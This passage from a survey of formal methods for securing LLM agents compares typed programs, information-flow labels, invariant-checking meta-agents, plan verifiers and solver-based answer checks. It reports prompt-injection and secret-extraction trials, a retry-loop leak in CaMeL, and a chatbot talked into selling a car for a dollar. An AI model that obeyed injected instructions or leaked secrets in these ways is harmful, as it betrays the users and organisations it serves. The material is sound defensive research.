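Odersky and colleagues tested TACIT on a software project with a directory of secret keys and documents. They paired each of 12 ordinary tasks with each of 10 injection attacks, for 120 trials. In 11 more trials, the user asked for secrets outright or pretended to have the authority to see them. The table shows the percentage of trials in which no secret appeared in the agent's output.

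| Model | Trials | With types | Without types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 120 with injections | 100% | 100% |
| | 11 malicious requests | 100% | 81.8% |
| | All 131 | 100% | 98.5% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 120 with injections | 100% | 97.5% |
| | 11 malicious requests | 100% | 27.3% |
| | All 131 | 100% | 91.6% |

Most of the difference comes from the 11 malicious requests. Without types, Sonnet resisted every injection and MiniMax resisted all but three. The perfect scores are also weaker evidence than they look, because 131 trials without a leak would not be surprising even if the true leak rate were 2%. The type system is a better reason to expect no leaks, because it applies to every program the agent could write, including any that an attacker might get it to write after studying the defence.

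Typed programs did not make the agents noticeably worse at their tasks. On τ²-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline and a shop, three models scored 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points higher with TACIT than with ordinary tool calls. Odersky and colleagues attribute the gains to clearer return types and the compiler's error messages. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software problems, MiniMax solved five fewer problems with TACIT, and its score fell from 43.3% to 41.7%.

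Odersky and colleagues also ran AgentDojo, a standard test of prompt injection, and compared TACIT with CaMeL, an earlier system that tracks data while a program runs. One of 1,926 attacks on TACIT succeeded, and even that one is debatable, because the agent booked the right hotel but quoted a review that mentioned the attacker's. They call the two systems' success on ordinary tasks comparable, which is true only on average. With OpenAI's o4-mini-high, TACIT completed 53% of the office tasks and CaMeL 81%. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, TACIT completed 64% of the travel tasks and CaMeL 1%.

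TACIT isn't designed to prevent wrong answers or timing leaks, in which the time a program takes reveals something about a secret. If the agent is allowed to run external commands, the types don't cover what those commands do, so Odersky and colleagues advise allowing only a few specific commands and adding a sandbox.

The design has two further limits. Someone has to mark the right files as secret, because the compiler treats a patient record saved in an ordinary folder as ordinary text. An attack can also still misdirect an agent within its permissions, for example by getting an agent that is allowed to cancel appointments to cancel the wrong one.

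### Labels that follow the data

*AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) presents an untyped language called LLMbda. Like CaMeL, it tracks data while the program runs, but the paper also proves that the tracking works. Every value carries a label, which can be S for secret, U for untrusted, both or neither. A text that combines a patient record with an email from outside gets both labels. Tools can check labels before they act, so an email tool can refuse to send anything marked S, and an appointment tool can refuse requests marked U.

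The conversation with the model also needs a label, because a reply may depend on anything earlier in it. Once the agent reads an outside email in its main conversation, every later reply is untrusted, and the appointment tool stops accepting requests. LLMbda's "fork" operation avoids this by copying the conversation, letting the agent read the email in the copy, returning a single value and discarding the rest. The returned value carries the label U, but the main conversation remains trusted.

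The central theorem is a form of noninterference, which means that secrets have no effect on public results. Language models choose their words at random, so the theorem compares probabilities. For a program that always finishes, it says that for any two secrets a and b and any public result r,

Pr(r | secret is a) = Pr(r | secret is b)

An observer who sees only public results therefore learns nothing about the secret. The theorem does not cover what an observer could learn from whether the program finishes.

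Garby and colleagues show why such a system needs a proof. Suppose a program sets a note to "no" and changes it to "yes" only if a bank balance is high. If the tracking marks the note as secret only when the program changes it, the note stays public when the balance is low, and anyone who reads it can tell that the balance is low. This type of leak has been known since the 1970s, and they found a version of it in CaMeL. They also found a leak outside the part of CaMeL that tracks data, in an ordinary Python loop that tries again when the policy blocks a program. Each refusal can reveal a little more of a secret. Fonseca and colleagues had found most of the faults in proved distributed systems at the same kind of boundary.

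Garby and colleagues wrote LLMbda's interpreter and its proofs in Lean. The proved interpreter is also the program that calls the model, which leaves less unproved code around it. Real policies need exceptions, for example when a clerk confirms that an outside email is genuine. LLMbda handles these with an explicit "endorse" operation, and a reviewer can find every place where a program uses it. A separate theorem shows that endorsing untrusted data doesn't weaken the protection of secrets.

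On AgentDojo's banking tasks, an agent built in LLMbda resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. It completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did with its policy checks off, and turning those checks on halves CaMeL's score. The two successful attacks don't necessarily contradict the theorem, because the benchmark counts outcomes an attacker wanted, while the theorem is about labels.

### Types for configuration files

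Developers often set up an agent in a configuration file that names a model, a prompt, some tools and a maximum number of steps. If the file gives the agent no way to stop sooner, the agent may use every step, and the developer gets no warning. *λ_A* (Liu, 2026) translates such files into a small typed language of the same name. In this language, a call to a model has the type Str → Str, meaning that it takes text and returns text, and fixₙ is a loop limited to n steps.

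Liu proved in Coq that the language is type-sound. A well-typed agent either returns a value of the right type or stops at a check the developer included. The proof assumes that every model and tool returns an answer, which real services sometimes fail to do.

Liu then ran a checker based on λ_A on 835 configurations from GitHub and found 786 of them, or 94.1%, incomplete. These were not necessarily faulty, since more than half were written for CrewAI, a framework whose users define tools in Python code instead of the configuration file. The checker most often flagged a missing tool for stopping, which it did in 483 files, but a refined version found that only 88 of these had no other way to stop.

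Liu inspected 50 of the complaints by hand, all from frameworks other than CrewAI, and found that 27 were justified, a precision of 54%. When the checker could also read the accompanying Python code, precision rose to 96% on the same sample and 100% on a larger one, although Liu judged the CrewAI results from general knowledge of the framework and didn't inspect each file. Developers could reasonably use the checker when it reads both the configuration file and the code, but the configuration file alone doesn't give it enough information.

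The types themselves guarantee little, because every model output has the type Str, which means text. "Give 300 mg" and "Give 3,000 mg" therefore have the same type, and a tool that expects a file name will accept either. A developer can add a guard that tests each reply as the agent runs, but the type checker won't report an error if the guard is missing.

Liu also states that fixₙ runs its body at most n times, which would let a developer calculate an agent's maximum cost in advance. The proof assumes that the body calls the loop again at most once. The typing rule does not enforce this. It requires only that the body have the type (τ → τ) → (τ → τ), so the body may use the function it receives as often as it likes. Consider an agent that gets a draft from the model and passes it through the loop twice:

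λs. λx. s (s (model x))

Here s is the same loop with one step fewer. The body is well typed, because "model" and s both turn text into text. If U(n) is the number of times it runs, then U(0) = 0 and

U(n) = 1 + 2U(n − 1) = 2ⁿ − 1

The loop still ends, because the limit falls by one at each level. But with a limit of 20, the body runs 1,048,575 times. At one cent per model call, this agent would cost $10,485.75, whereas the 20 steps in Liu's example can't cost more than $0.20.

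The usual agent loop calls itself once per step, so the bound on steps holds for most configurations. To guarantee the bound for every well-typed agent, the typing rule would have to forbid using s more than once, a restriction that some existing type systems can enforce.

### Experts write the ontology, models write the agents

Types are more informative when they describe the domain an agent works in, as the declarations in EVA and (ML)² did for expert systems. Sterling (2026), in *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies*, returns to this approach but now divides the work between a human expert and a language model. The expert writes an ontology, which declares the kinds of thing in the domain, the processes that affect them and the rules they must obey. The model then derives roles for several agents and invariants for the whole system, and turns them into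 code.

Each agent sees only the data that its role requires, and can only propose changes. A central program, the "meta-agent", works out what state a proposal would produce and accepts the proposal only if that state satisfies every invariant. It logs each decision with the reason. Suppose two agents share a budget of $100,000, and one proposes to spend $45,000 and the other $60,000. Either request fits the budget alone, but together they come to $105,000, so the meta-agent accepts whichever arrives first and rejects the other.

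Sterling proves that if the initial state satisfies the invariants, so does every state the system can reach. The argument is the same as for the 1,500 mg limit in the dosing example, except that Sterling's program tests each result as it runs, whereas VDM relies on a proof about each operation in advance. The theorem therefore holds whatever the agents propose, and types prevent them from changing the state in any other way.

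Sterling built the system to determine when Arizona's public health insurance pays for drug tests. A patient who has had no positive result for more than 90 days may have three detailed tests in 90 days. Suppose such a patient has one on 23 March, and on 26 March a cheaper screening test detects opioids. His clinic orders another detailed test that day to confirm the result. The billing agent, which has access only to past claims, counts this as the second of three. But the positive screening has moved the patient into a category that allows only one detailed test per week, so the insurer won't pay. The meta-agent has access to both the past claims and the screening result, so it can reject the claim.

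The theorem does not guarantee that the invariants match the insurer's rules, and Sterling explicitly excludes badly specified invariants from the guarantee. A language model derives the invariants, and an expert can check them by following a patient through each stage and looking for forbidden steps that the system would allow. The evidence that this works is Sterling's own experience in seven domains. Sterling's theorem, like the xv6 theorem, would hold for a system that did nothing.

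### Checking a whole plan

The meta-agent examines one change at a time. In *Guardians of the Agents*, Meijer proposes that the agent submit a complete plan, written as a small program, which runs only after a verifier has checked it against a set of rules. Because the model writes the plan before it reads any emails, instructions hidden in an email can't add a step. If a malicious request or tool description leads the model to write a bad plan, the verifier can still reject it. For example, a rule might forbid copying anything from fetched emails into the body of a message to an outside address, and existing program-analysis tools can check whether a plan could do this.

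One of Meijer's examples shows how easily a rule can be too weak. A user asks an agent to delete foo.txt and bar.txt, and the agent plans to delete every file whose name ends in ".txt". The obvious postcondition says that foo.txt and bar.txt no longer exist, and this plan satisfies it. Meijer's remedy is a frame condition, which says what must stay the same, like the last line of AddRule in the Z specification. He adds it to the description of the deletion tool, but the user's request needs one too:

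∀ f: f ∉ {foo.txt, bar.txt} ⇒ (f ∈ files′ ⇔ f ∈ files)

where files and files′ are the sets of files before and after. With both conditions in place, any other text file is a counterexample, and the verifier rejects the plan.

Meijer's talk *Return of the Theorem* (2026) applies the method to a car dealer's chatbot that a customer persuaded to sell a car for one dollar. The plan defines a set of possible deals, and the dealer's rules define the set of permitted ones. An SMT solver looks for a deal in the plan whose price is below the minimum for that car model. If it finds one, the system discards the plan and asks for another, which takes little effort. In another talk, *I've never seen anything scarier than an LLM with tool calls* (2026), Meijer proposes that agents submit a machine-checkable safety proof with each plan.

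Meijer had no measurements of how planning in advance affects an agent's performance. TACIT's results suggest that writing programs does little harm to performance, but its agents can look at one result before writing the next program. An agent that must commit to a plan before opening an email may find it harder to handle what the email asks for. The dealer also has to express its rules in logic, and in Meijer's design a model translates the user's request into logic.

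### Checking an answer against a written policy

Amazon sells a service that translates policies from English into logic and checks a chatbot's answers against them. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, describes how it works. Language models turn the policy into typed variables and rules, which a person can review and test. Later, they turn each answer into premises and a conclusion. An SMT solver then checks whether the conclusion follows from the rules and premises. The answer is valid if the conclusion follows from them and invalid if it contradicts them. Otherwise, the conclusion depends on something the answer leaves out.

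In one paper's example, a park charges $50, or 75% of that in the low season. People over 65 get 40% off but pay a $10 processing fee, and a 10% tax applies to the final expense. Visitors can pay up to half the fee before tax with credits, which cost $0.60 per dollar of value and are sold in multiples of five, but using credits reduces the discount to 25%. A senior with $35.40 asks a chatbot whether that is enough in the low season, and it says no.

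- Without credits, the fee is 0.6 × $37.50 + $10 = $32.50, or $35.75 with tax, which is too much.
- With credits, the fee is 0.75 × $37.50 + $10 = $38.125. The visitor covers $15 of it with credits that cost $9 and pays the other $23.125 in cash. The total expense is $32.125, or $35.34 with tax, which is just enough.

The solver found the solution with credits, so the service did not approve the answer. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.1 both judged the answer correct.

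An and colleagues also tested the service on 1,689 answers, of which 1,131 were correct. By default, three models translate each answer, and the service approves the answer only if their translations agree. The last column is calculated from the paper's counts.

| Checker | Correct answers approved | Wrong answers approved | Share of approvals that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solver, three translations that agree | 169 of 1,131 | 10 of 558 | 5.6% |
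| Solver, one translation | 317 | 27 | 7.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge | 400 | 35 | 8.0% |
| The same, with extended thinking | 622 | 49 | 7.3% |

AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) advertises up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses. In this test, the service recognised only 15% of correct responses. The paper's own 99.4% is for a different measure, soundness, which it defines as one minus the share of all answers that the service wrongly approved, so a service that approved nothing would score 100%. The service approved far fewer wrong answers than Sonnet, but mainly because it approved far fewer answers overall. An answer approved by the service is only slightly more likely to be correct than one approved by Sonnet.

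The solver is unlikely to be the main source of the ten wrong approvals. If the policy or the answer is mistranslated into logic, a wrong answer can still follow from that logic. The translation can also leave out a relevant detail. In an example from AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, a student claims that he may hand in homework late because he has a fake doctor's note. If the policy has no variable for whether a note is genuine, the service may find the claim valid. According to the same page, the service does not protect against prompt injection, and it reports problems but does not block answers.

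One group of researchers wrote 88 rules for the actions of an agent that handles medical records, and programmed 23 of them by hand. In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, another group (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) used a language model to translate more of the rules into Cedar, a language for access rules. A program checked the result for contradictions and mismatched types, and another language model judged whether it preserved the rules' meaning.

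When Mondl and colleagues replayed recordings of ordinary tasks, the new rules blocked 94% to 100% of the runs in which the agent tried to change a record. They count this as better coverage, but a hospital might conclude that the agent can no longer do its job. Many of the blocks came from a rule that every change needs confirmation, and an agent in a recording can't respond to a refusal by asking for confirmation. The test therefore doesn't show how many of the blocks would be justified, or how useful the agent would be in practice.

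### What still needs trust

None of these approaches relies on the agent's model to behave well. They differ in what they rely on instead.

| Approach | When it checks | What has to be right |
|---|---|---|
| TACIT | Before each program runs | Scala's compiler, the capability library, the local model, and the lists of secret files and permitted commands |
| LLMbda | While the program runs | Lean, the labels on data and tools, and every use of "endorse" |
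| λ_A | Before anyone uses the agent | The translation of the configuration file, and the assumption that every call returns |
| Sterling's ontologies | Before each change of state | The ontology, the invariants derived from it, and the recorded facts |
| Meijer's plans | Before the plan runs | The verifier, the rules, and the descriptions of what each tool does |
| Amazon's checks | After the model answers | The translations of the policy and of each answer |

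Language models reappear in several of these lists, and it matters how often someone has to trust their work. An expert can review Sterling's invariants once, and the system can reuse them for every decision, but Amazon's service needs a new translation for each answer, and nobody has time to review each translation.

Even a single review can go wrong. In *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025) asked people to review changes to access rules. On the hardest part, the reviewers were right only 39% of the time, but 93% of the time when a tool gave them a precise description of the requests the rules allowed.

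*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, by Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, describes an automatic way to find mistakes in translating rules into logic. A model translates a rule into logic, back into English and into logic again, and a solver checks whether the two logical versions are equivalent. A difference reveals a mistake, but agreement is weaker evidence that there is none. If the first translation drops an exception, the English version will probably omit it too, and the two logical versions will then agree.

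Rules about files and folders avoid much of this difficulty because a program can identify files and folders exactly, as it can Omohundro's cryptographic keys. For a rule about "medically necessary" tests, someone has to define "necessary" before a type checker or solver can help.
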